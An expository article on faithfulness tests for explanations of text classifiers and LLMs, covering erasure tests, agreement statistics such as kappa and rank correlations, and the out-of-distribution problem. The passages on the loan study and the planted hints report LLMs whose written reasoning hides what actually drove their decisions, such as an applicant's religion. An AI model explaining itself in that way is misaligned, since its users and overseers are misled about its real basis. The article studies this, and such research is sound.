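# Do faithfulness tests for explanations of text classifiers agree, and does the answer depend on the data?

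## What is a faithfulness test, and why are there so many?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or harmless for an online comment, or approve or reject for a loan application. Some text classifiers are small models trained for a single task. Others are large language models (LLMs), general text-producing systems that a user can instruct to pick one of several fixed answers. Except in the simplest classifiers, nobody can follow in detail how the input words lead to the label, so researchers have developed methods for explaining the output. A faithfulness test checks whether such an explanation reflects what actually determined the output.

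No single faithfulness test has become the standard. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on automatic evaluation of explanations, found 362 relevant publications, and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The count includes work on images as well as text, and on qualities other than faithfulness, but it gives an idea of how many tests there are to choose from.

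### One review and its explanations

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple sentiment classifier to sentences from film reviews and looked at the weight it had learned for each word. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted towards a positive label, but so did "Spielberg". Many of Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so his name predicts a positive label even though it doesn't express praise.

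Suppose a classifier of this kind receives the review "Spielberg has made an enjoyable film". It starts from −1.0 and adds each word's weight, which is 2.0 for "Spielberg", 0.4 for "enjoyable" and zero for the rest (these numbers are invented). The total is 1.4, and the classifier labels any review with a total above zero "positive".

An explanation of this output can take several forms. An attribution scores each input word by its importance to the output. A rationale selects a subset of the input words as the basis of the output. Many papers call it a highlight, partly because "rationale" suggests human-like intent, as Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) note in *Teach Me to Explain*. A written explanation is free text and can draw on information that is not in the input. An LLM may produce one after its answer or as reasoning before the answer (the "chain of thought"). The table gives two versions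 of each form for the Spielberg review.

| Form | Agrees with the weights | Convincing but false |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "Spielberg" 2.0, "enjoyable" 0.4 | "enjoyable" 2.0, "Spielberg" 0.4 |
| Rationale | "Spielberg" | "enjoyable" |
| Written explanation | "Positive, because the film is by Spielberg." | "Positive, because the reviewer enjoyed the film." |

Removing "Spielberg" lowers the total to −0.6 and turns the label negative, while removing "enjoyable" leaves a total of 1.0, so the label stays positive. Most people would still prefer the right-hand column, because they would judge the review by the word "enjoyable" themselves.

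The two columns differ in what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many authors conflated the two, and they thought this dangerous because a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction about reoffending may take it for the model's real basis. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do well with it because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the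 marked words have nothing to do with how the model decided.

Real classifiers do make decisions on such odd grounds. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes one that labelled "Really good movie" as negative because the weight of "good" (0.231) was slightly smaller in magnitude than the weight of "movie" (−0.236).

With an LLM, the gap between explanation and behaviour can be much harder to spot. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had LLMs decide on loan applications. In one pair of applications with identical finances, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. The model's reasoning never cited religion as a factor. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.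 Most readers would accept either explanation on its own, and only comparing the two reveals the omission. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion.

### Why there is usually no answer key

We can look up the right explanation for the Spielberg review because the classifier is a short list of weights. A neural network may have millions or billions of weights, and no single one corresponds to a word's influence. Some researchers look for traces of an explanation in the network's internal signals, but Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a match with selected signals may capture only part of the computation.

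Asking people to grade the explanations does not avoid the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg object that if people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. A strange explanation is also ambiguous. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the example of a sentiment classifier whose explanation points to words like "the" and "a" instead of "awesome" and "great". The explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the classifier has picked up a quirk of its training data.

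What remains is to work out some observable consequence that a faithful explanation should have, and to check for that. If "Spielberg" drove the label, then removing "Spielberg" should weaken it. Every such step needs an assumption about how models work. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests of their day:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
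- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar as well.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently of one another, so one can erase words and watch the output.

None of these assumptions is safe. Lyu and colleagues offer sorting algorithms as a counterexample to the first, since they return the same sorted list by quite different procedures. The third fails whenever one word changes the effect of another, as "not" does with "good". Erasing words also leaves broken sentences, so a classifier may lose confidence because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing.

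Even where the assumption holds, the consequence is usually necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so an unfaithful explanation may show it too. For example, a rationale that selects every word in the review passes a test that erases the selected words, because the classifier has nothing left to go on, yet it tells the reader nothing. Lyu and colleagues conclude that such tests can disprove faithfulness but cannot establish it, though an explanation that passes many of them deserves more confidence than one that passes only one.

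Failing a test should be more informative than passing it, but only if a faithful explanation really must meet the test's condition. For example, in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked an LLM to label short texts by sentiment and name the single most important word. They counted the explanation as faithful if blanking out that word changed the label. The model's own choices passed in 12.4% of cases. Doi and colleagues then blanked out each word in turn to find the one with the largest effect on the model's confidence, and that word passed in only 34.2% of cases. The test itself therefore accounts for part of the model's low score, since even the best available one-word explanation failed in roughly two thirds of the texts, presumably because several words supported the label together.

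*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit the explanations that LLMs give of their own answers, and that asking for an explanation may itself alter the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do, as they should if they are informative about the model. Other models predicted an LLM's behaviour better when they had its explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing LLMs the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is consistent with the loan example, because an explanation can leave out religion and still carry useful information about how the model treats debt.

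Another source of variety would remain even if every assumption held. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that an attribution or a rationale does not specify what it claims about the model. Suppose the review is changed to "Spielberg has made a masterpiece", "masterpiece" also has a weight of 2.0, and the rationale for the positive label is "Spielberg". The claim that the label depended on "Spielberg" is false, since "masterpiece" alone keeps the total at 1.0, but the claim that "Spielberg" was enough for the label is true, since it alone also gives 1.0. A test that erases the rationale and a test that keeps only the rationale will therefore return opposite verdicts, and neither will be in error. On this view, some disagreement between tests is to be expected, and the sensible response is to ask which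 claim matters for the use at hand. That seems right for cases like this one, though a test can still measure its own claim badly.

### Word matching, judges and reruns

Faithfulness tests fall into three families. A lexical check uses string or pattern matching to decide whether an explanation mentions something. A judge-based check uses a separate language model to assess the explanation. A behavioural test reruns the classifier on altered text and compares its outputs with what the explanation implies. The term "model-based" covers both judge-based checks and behavioural tests, although the former use a model to read the explanation and the latter experiment on the model being explained.

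A written explanation of the original review's label might read, "Spielberg directed the film, but the label is positive because the reviewer found it enjoyable." A lexical check for "Spielberg" passes this explanation because it contains the name. An LLM judge asked whether the explanation presents Spielberg as a reason for the label would probably fail it. A behavioural test would delete "enjoyable" from the review and also fail the explanation, because the label stays positive.

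Lexical and judge-based checks require someone to know beforehand what the explanation ought to mention. Researchers usually arrange this by planting a cue, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and running the model with and without it. They then keep only the cases in which adding the cue changed the output in the expected direction. So a check that appears to use only text often depends on an earlier behavioural experiment.

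The form of the explanation and the access to the model also limit which tests can be used. A written explanation is not part of the review, so it cannot be deleted from the review as a rationale can. Sun describes tests for this case that insert a word into the input and look for that word in the explanation. Many tests also need the classifier's confidence in its label, which some commercial LLMs do not provide. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided this problem by using only the model's answers. They had LLMs list the important words in a film review, replaced those words with a redaction mark, and checked in a fresh session whether the model could still identify the sentiment.

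### Naturalistic, synthetic and adversarial data

A test also needs texts to run on. Naturalistic data are texts or records from ordinary use that nobody created to provoke a particular model behaviour, such as reviews people posted after seeing a film. Synthetic data are inputs that a procedure generated or edited, often so that the correct explanation is known. Adversarial data are inputs that someone chose or edited to mislead the classifier or expose unfaithful explanations.

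These labels overlap, because "naturalistic" and "synthetic" describe where a text came from, while "adversarial" describes its purpose. Wang and Culotta, for example, collected the negative sentences that contain "Spielberg" and others in which a misleading word pushes the classifier toward the wrong label. Real reviewers wrote those sentences, but the way Wang and Culotta selected them makes them adversarial. A program that turns "Terrible movie" into "Fantastic movie" produces synthetic text that isn't misleading. The loan applications of Arcuschin and colleagues are also synthetic, and most would pass for ordinary paperwork, yet adding one sentence was enough to reveal an influence that was absent from the model's reasoning.

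Two studies can therefore differ in the origin of their texts, the purpose of those texts and how natural they look, all at once. If two tests agree on planted cues but disagree on ordinary reviews, the distinction between adversarial and naturalistic data only begins to explain why.

### What hangs on the choice

People use these tests to decide which model's reasoning to rely on and which explanation method to adopt, and the choice of test can change both decisions. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) took 10,276 cases in which a planted hint had changed an LLM's answer and checked in three ways whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The rate of acknowledgement was 74.4% with word matching, 82.6% with word matching backed up by a panel of LLM judges, and 69.7% with a single, stricter LLM judge. The ranking of the twelve models also changed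 between the combined method and the strict judge, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B rising from ninth to third. *DocXEval* (2026) compared explanation methods for models that process documents, and the rankings from two of its faithfulness metrics did not correlate with those from the other metrics.

Changing the data can have a similar effect, even when the tests stay the same. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama2-70B for two kinds of explanation, a list of important words and a minimal edit of the text that should reverse the answer. The edits tested as faithful on film reviews but not on the other three datasets. The word lists tested as faithful on a set of simple reading questions and on a task about whether one passage follows from another, but not on film reviews. The kind of explanation a researcher would recommend for this model could therefore depend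 on which dataset they used.

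## How is agreement between two tests measured?

The disagreements described so far were of different kinds. Young's three checks gave different verdicts on individual cases and also put the models in a different order, while the metrics in *DocXEval* differed over the order of explanation methods. "Do these two tests agree?" can therefore mean three things:

- Do they give the same verdict on each explanation? This matters to someone who wants to keep the faithful explanations and discard the rest.
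- Do they rank explanation methods alike? This matters to someone who is choosing a method.
- Do they rank models alike? This matters to someone who is choosing a model.

Two tests can rank models identically but disagree about many individual explanations. This happens, for example, when a strict test passes exactly half as many explanations as a lenient one for every model. Two tests can also agree on 95% of explanations but rank two models differently, if the models' pass rates are only one or two percentage points apart.

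### Verdicts on individual explanations

Many papers report a test's overall rate, meaning the share of explanations that pass. Two tests with the same rate can pass different explanations. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) shows this for a related problem, checking whether the sources cited in an AI-written report support its claims. Two automatic judges found support for 51.2% and 52.1% of the same 9,226 claims, but gave the same verdict on only 74.9% of them. Their overall rates were similar because their disagreements, on about 2,300 claims, ran in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

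Two tests can pass nearly the same number of explanations but disagree on many of them. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two tests to explanations that LLMs had written. One test averages three separate checks into a score. The other edits the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer. For GPT-4o-mini on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the tests disagreed on 81 explanations (48.2% of the total). Of these, 42 passed only the first test and 39 only the second, so the overall pass counts differed by just three. The counts were this close partly because Dhaini and colleagues set the first test's pass mark at the 75th percentile of the scores in each dataset. A different pass mark would have changed that test's overall pass rate.

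To measure agreement properly, one has to go back to the individual verdicts. In this invented example, tests A and B judge the same 100 explanations:

| | B: unfaithful | B: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unfaithful | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| A: faithful | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of explanations on which the verdicts match:

raw agreement = (41 + 41) / 100 = 82%

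Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two tests that gave either verdict at random with equal probability would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is the agreement we would expect if each test kept its overall rate of "unfaithful" verdicts but assigned them at random. Here each test labels half of the explanations unfaithful, so both would do so by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. Both would label the explanation faithful in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%.

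kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

A kappa of 0.64 means the tests reach 64% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Chance agreement has more than one definition. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, describes one in which each observer tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement on a yes/no question is always 50%. Cohen's definition instead uses how often each observer says yes. The two definitions give the same result in the invented example but differ when most verdicts are the same. If both tests had passed 90 of the 100 explanations, Cohen's chance agreement would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, and the same raw agreement of 82% would give a kappa of zero. A kappa is therefore hard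 to interpret without the tests' pass rates.

Neither raw agreement nor kappa reveals whether one test is stricter. Suppose that A alone had flagged all 18 disputed explanations as unfaithful. Raw agreement would still be 82% and kappa would barely move, to 0.65, but A would now flag 59 explanations and B only 41. McNemar's test, a significance test for paired yes/no data, picks up this imbalance. If b is the number of explanations that only A flags and c the number that only B flags, the statistic is

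McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The original example gives 0² / 18 = 0, and the lopsided version gives 18² / 18 = 18. If the two tests had the same overall rate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 18 is strong evidence that A is stricter. The 5% figure is an approximation that is less accurate when there are few disagreements. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that a variant, the mid-p test, performs well in small and moderate samples.

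Two tests can disagree often and still have a low McNemar statistic, because it measures how unevenly the disputed explanations are split between those that pass only the first test and those that pass only the second. In the results of Dhaini and colleagues for Mistral-7B, on a task about spotting the sarcastic sentence in a pair, the two tests disagreed on 48.6% of explanations, almost exactly the proportion for GPT-4o-mini above. But 83 of the 88 disputed explanations for Mistral-7B passed only the first test, so McNemar's statistic is about 69, compared with 0.1 for GPT-4o-mini. A different pass mark might remove much of the disagreement for Mistral-7B. It is less likely to help with GPT-4o-mini, where the tests pass about equally many explanations but not the same ones.

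### Rankings of methods and models

For rankings, the usual statistics are Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations. Both run from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between an item's two ranks, squared and added up over all n items:

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of items. If C is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders, then

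Kendall's τ = (C − D) / (n × (n − 1) / 2)

These formulas assume no ties. In another invented example, test B ranks six explanation methods in the same order as test A, except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth. Each method's rank differs by 1, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Three of the 15 pairs are reversed, so Kendall's correlation is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, a Spearman value from one paper and a Kendall value from another are not directly comparable. Kendall's is easier to interpret, since 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order. Spearman's gives extra weight to large differences in rank because it squares them.

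Shanklin and colleagues instead call two tests rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for at least one output. A single constructed case can therefore prove that two tests are not interchangeable, but measuring how often they conflict in practice requires a correlation or an agreement rate.

Correlations over a handful of items are very uncertain. Six methods can be ranked in 720 orders, and 21 of these have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.83 with any fixed ranking. Two unrelated tests would therefore reach that value about 3% of the time, or 6% if we also count equally strong negative correlations. A single item can also change the result a lot. If one method moves from first to last and the other five keep their order, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.14.

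Ranking twelve models gives only a slightly more precise correlation than ranking six methods. Young found a Spearman correlation of 0.67 between the model rankings from the combined method and from the strict judge, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, which is compatible with anything from near-independence to close agreement. Although Young had 10,276 cases, the width of this interval depends on the number of models, because the margin of error in the formula shrinks only with the square root of three less than that number. Two models, Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, moved six places each and account for most of the disagreement. Recomputing the correlation from Young's rates without them gives 0.93. I would not read this as evidence that the tests agree, since there is no good reason to leave those two out, but it shows how much the correlation depends on which models are in the study.

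The bootstrap is another way to obtain an interval, and it needs no special formula. A researcher draws 100 explanations at random from the 100 in the table, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps both verdicts for each one drawn. The researcher computes kappa for this new sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the kappa of 0.64, that range is roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

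A bootstrap interval covers only the kind of variation that the researcher resampled. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied explanations of an image classifier and checked whether each faithfulness test ranked the explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. Its bootstrap interval was narrow, from 0.46 to 0.50, because they had 10,000 images. But they used only one neural network, so the interval does not show how the result would change with another, and Tomsett and colleagues warn against generalising from this result.

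Resampling the explanations behind a ranking of six methods indicates how stable that ranking is, but not whether two tests would agree about other methods. One could resample the methods instead, but a resample of six contains on average only four different methods, too few for a dependable confidence interval.

### Agreement between explanation methods

In a separate debate, researchers also use rank correlation to compare two explanation methods. Each method ranks the words of a text by importance, and the correlation measures how similar the two rankings are. This comparison does not involve a faithfulness test.

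The debate began with attention weights, numbers inside many language models that control how much the model draws on each word. People often display these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they are not explanations, because their rankings correlated only weakly with those from two simple attribution methods. Other researchers then began to present higher correlations with established methods as a sign of greater faithfulness.

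*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this makes sense by comparing attention with five more recent attribution methods on two film-review datasets and three datasets of sentence or question pairs. On DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's LLMs), attention correlated weakly with the other methods, but those methods also correlated weakly with one another. Apart from two pairs of methods, no average Kendall correlation exceeded 0.29 on any dataset. Those two pairs had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6, and in each pair one method's implementation builds on the other's. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same theoretical quantity in different ways, had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.18.

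The correlation also depended on the type of classifier. On long film reviews, two of the attribution methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients, had a correlation of 0.65 for a BiLSTM (an older kind of network) and 0.11 for DistilBERT.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by how well they agree with established methods. If those methods do not agree with one another, none of them can serve as the standard for a new one. There may also be several reasonable rankings of the same words. A correlation over all words can make similar explanations look unrelated. In one review, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average correlation was 0.01 because they ranked the words differently.

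The objections are convincing, and they apply to any attribution method, not only to attention. The proposed replacement is weaker. It involves trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the intended use, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. The human check on its own would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Two faithfulness tests can agree even when the explanation methods they evaluate disagree. For example, LIME and Integrated Gradients can give different explanations of the same review, and both tests can rate LIME's explanation as faithful and Integrated Gradients' as unfaithful.

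### When tests share an error

None of these statistics compares the tests' results with the correct answer. Tomsett and colleagues note that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability does not guarantee validity. If two tests both erase words, the broken sentences can lead both to pass an explanation that had nothing to do with the label, and their kappa could still be 1.

Agreement is especially weak evidence when the tests are constructed similarly. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which studies the faithfulness of LLMs' reasoning in different languages, uses two measures, the change in a probability and the change in its logarithm. They rank individual responses almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. This suggests that the choice of scale makes little difference, but the agreement was almost certain from the start, so it isn't independent confirmation.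 *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found more broadly that metrics with similar mechanisms rank explanation methods similarly, while metrics designed to fix the shortcomings of others produce notably different rankings.

Different tests can miss the same unfaithful explanations. Young's word matching and LLM judges work in different ways, but all of them use only the reasoning that the model wrote down. If a model wrote that it chose an answer because a professor suggested it, when something else in the prompt actually caused the choice, all of these tests might pass the explanation.

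## How do tests of word-importance explanations work, and do they agree?

Most tests of attributions and rationales are behavioural tests that remove words from the text and measure how the classifier's output changes. They differ in which words they remove, what, if anything, they put in their place, and how they turn the change in output into a score.

### Four tests, step by step

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency became standard through ERASER, a benchmark for rationales that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Both start from the classifier's confidence in its label on the full text, written here as p(full text):

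comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the classifier's confidence drops when the rationale is removed. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone keeps confidence high. Sufficiency is negative when the classifier is more confident with only the rationale than with the whole text.

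To test an attribution this way, researchers treat its highest-scoring words as a rationale. Longer rationales tend to do better on both tests, so a fair comparison uses rationales of the same length. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) averaged the scores over rationales containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

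The two tests can rank rationales in opposite orders. Suppose a neural classifier gives the review "Enjoyable and never dull" a probability of 0.95 of being positive (all the probabilities are invented), and we compare two one-word rationales:

| Rationale | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness | Confidence in it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | 0.45 ("Enjoyable and dull") | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
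| "enjoyable" | 0.80 ("and never dull") | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

"Never" scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it makes the review negative, but the word means little on its own. "Enjoyable" scores higher on sufficiency because it is enough for a positive label, though the label stays positive without it since "never dull" is also praise. Both results are correct, and they conflict because, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, presenting words as a rationale does not specify what is being claimed about them.

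The two scores cannot conflict in the classifier from the Spielberg example, which adds up the weights of the words. Both scores then depend only on the rationale's total weight, so the rationale with the larger total scores better on both. The scores can rank two rationales in opposite orders only when one word's effect depends on another, as with "never" and "dull".

The other two tests use an attribution's scores directly. For leave-one-out correlation, a researcher deletes one word, records how far the classifier's output f falls, puts the word back, and repeats this for every word. The test score is the correlation between the drops and the attribution:

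leave-one-out correlation = correlation, over all words i, between score(i) and f(full text) − f(text without i)

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the attribution as a forecast. If a set of words S disappears, the output should fall by the sum of their scores. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast over many random sets:

infidelity = average over S of [sum of scores in S − (f(full text) − f(text without S))]²

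*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a score of zero means the explanation perfectly predicts how the model's output changes, but only for the kind of input change the researcher tried. Yeh and colleagues' definition also allows changes other than deletion, such as adding random noise to the input.

For "Spielberg has made an enjoyable film", f can be the classifier's total. If each word has an even chance of being in S, three possible attributions score as follows:

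| Attribution | Leave-one-out correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" 2.0, "enjoyable" 0.4 (correct) | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Spielberg" 0.4, "enjoyable" 2.0 (swapped) | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| "Spielberg" 4.0, "enjoyable" 0.8 (correct but doubled) | 1.00 | 2.48 |

Correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so the doubled attribution does as well on it as the correct one. On infidelity, the doubled attribution does worse than the swapped one, which has the two words the wrong way round. Correlation is the better test for someone who only wants to know which words matter most, unless they rescale the attributions before computing infidelity.

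A test's name does not reliably indicate what it measures. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "faithfulness estimate" for a test much like leave-one-out correlation and "faithfulness correlation" for a version that removes sets of features. Its "sufficiency" test measures whether inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction, rather than what happens when only the rationale is kept.

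### The trouble with missing words

All four tests usually require the classifier to label text that nobody would write. For example, a classifier trained on complete film reviews may be given only the word "Never", and nothing in its training data determines how it should respond. The usual version of this objection is that the strangeness of the text may itself lower the classifier's confidence.

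Hase and colleagues were not convinced by that version. They argue that for a given trained classifier the cause is clear, since someone replaced the words and the output changed. They object instead that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on text unlike that data, the output depends partly on the network's random starting values and on technical settings. They imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its output, we replace the word with a mask, a placeholder for missing text. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for the mask, which training never shaped.

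To measure the problem, they trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small transformers common in text classification, ten times each on film-review sentences and on sentence pairs. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways: deleting them, masking them, hiding them from the network's attention mechanism, replacing their internal representation with zeros, and averaging over substitutes from another language model. Masking and hiding reduced accuracy least. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zeros than with masks. The missing words were the same, so the difference must come from how they were removed.

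Hase and colleagues proposed adding to the training data a copy of every text with at least half its words missing. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods they retested. It also changed which explanations looked faithful. On the sentence pairs, the explanation method Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME with ordinary training (11.9 against 20.0, in percentage points), but LIME was better with the new training (27.1 against 31.0). Some of this change may reflect a real difference in faithfulness, because the retrained classifier is a different classifier. Still, a researcher who used only the ordinary version would not have known that the ranking could change with the training.

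*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) examines comparisons between classifiers. Its test masks words in order of importance until the classifier's label changes, and the score is higher when this takes fewer masks. BERT and RoBERTa detected toxicity in Wikipedia comments almost equally well, but BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. Even with every important word masked, RoBERTa's label stayed the same for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

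About 91% of those comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A classifier is therefore right to keep calling it harmless, yet it scores worse on the test for doing so. Crothers and colleagues also give the example of a phrase from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". Masking the three most important words reduced the classifier's confidence from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking two more raised it to 94.8%, although only "words" was left.

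The effect of masking also depends on text length. In short film reviews, masking two words produced internal representations far from those of the training texts. Individual masks had less effect on the longer Wikipedia comments, but changing the label required masking many more words, on average about 70% of the comment for BERT and 88% for RoBERTa.

Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores should not be used to decide which of two classifiers is more interpretable, but they still consider the scores meaningful for comparing explanations of the same classifier. The reversal between LIME and Anchors suggests that those comparisons also need some caution.

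### Remedies since then

Several later proposals try to make the altered text less strange. For each type of input, *DocXEval* tries several replacements on randomly chosen features and keeps the one that reduces the model's performance least. Every replacement removes the same information, so any extra loss in performance probably comes from input that is unfamiliar to the model.

"Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency fade words instead of removing them, shrinking each word's internal representation by an amount that depends on its importance score. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses them alongside the original tests, describing them as more accurate. Fading avoids a hard cut-off between selected and unselected words, but classifiers aren't normally trained on partly faded words either.

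A third approach is to train the model on altered text before the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that a masking test is valid only if the model's training included masked text. F-Fidelity (2025) fine-tunes an existing model on altered inputs before testing it. But people usually need explanations of the model already in use, not of an adapted copy. Another proposal, adversarial sensitivity, avoids deletion and examines how explanations respond to adversarial attacks.

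### Comparing explanations with random words

Removing words from a text usually lowers the classifier's confidence whichever words they are, so a large drop does not show that an explanation chose well. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. They keep the selected words, alter the rest, and calculate how much of the original confidence remains:

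retained signal = (p(selection kept) − p(empty text)) / (p(full text) − p(empty text))

This is a rescaled form of sufficiency in which higher is better. The explanation's win rate is the share of random selections that it beats, so chance would give 50%. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 60% as faithful and one below 50% as "anti-faithful". Random selections also leave broken text behind, so comparing against them cancels out at least part of its effect.

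The tests either delete the words an explanation doesn't select or replace them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would reveal the label. The second method is called retrieval infill. In one example, the explanation for a positive review selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". With deletion, the explanation retains 79% of the signal and has a win rate of 92%. With infill, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", and these figures fall to 39% and 68%. Infill preserves the length of the text, but the result is still not natural English.

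Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment covers seven LLMs with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). For up to 500 texts per dataset, they selected the top 20% of words according to two attribution methods. One method uses attention weights, and the other uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word.

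With deletion, the explanations did worse than chance in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest score to a function word near the start of the text, such as "a". Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, so sampling error could explain some of them. It is unlikely to explain others, such as 29.5% for GPT-2's gradient explanations on sentence pairs. Only the comparison with random selections revealed these failures.

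Switching from deletion to infill could reverse which explanations a researcher would prefer. For Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rate of the attention explanations fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while that of the gradient explanations stayed at about 83%.

Such large changes were rare, however. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate of 55% as the threshold for positive evidence, and the two operators gave win rates on opposite sides of it in only 5 of the 28 attention comparisons. They therefore agreed in 82% of comparisons, and Cohen's kappa calculated from their results is 0.62. Each verdict concerns a whole dataset, so agreement on individual explanations could be lower.

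Whether deletion or infill gives the higher win rate seems to depend on text length. On the three datasets of short texts, deletion gave the higher rate in 14 of 21 attention comparisons. On long film reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, sometimes by a lot (91.8% against 71.3% for Llama-3.2). Basu and Chakraborty suggest that this is because deleting most of a long review leaves a severely degraded text, whereas infill keeps it at its normal length. That is plausible, but a result from four of seven models is weak evidence that infill generally gives higher rates on long texts.

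Masking worked well for BERT but poorly for GPT-2. On short film reviews, GPT-2's attention explanations had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with masks. BERT was originally trained with masks, unlike GPT-2. The wording of the prompt also changed which explanation method did better. On the same dataset, GPT-2's attention explanations beat its gradient explanations by 10.7 points with one prompt and lost by 11.8 with another. GPT-2 had a win rate of 15.8% on French film reviews but 37.6% on English review sentences translated into French, so the choice of texts mattered even within one language.

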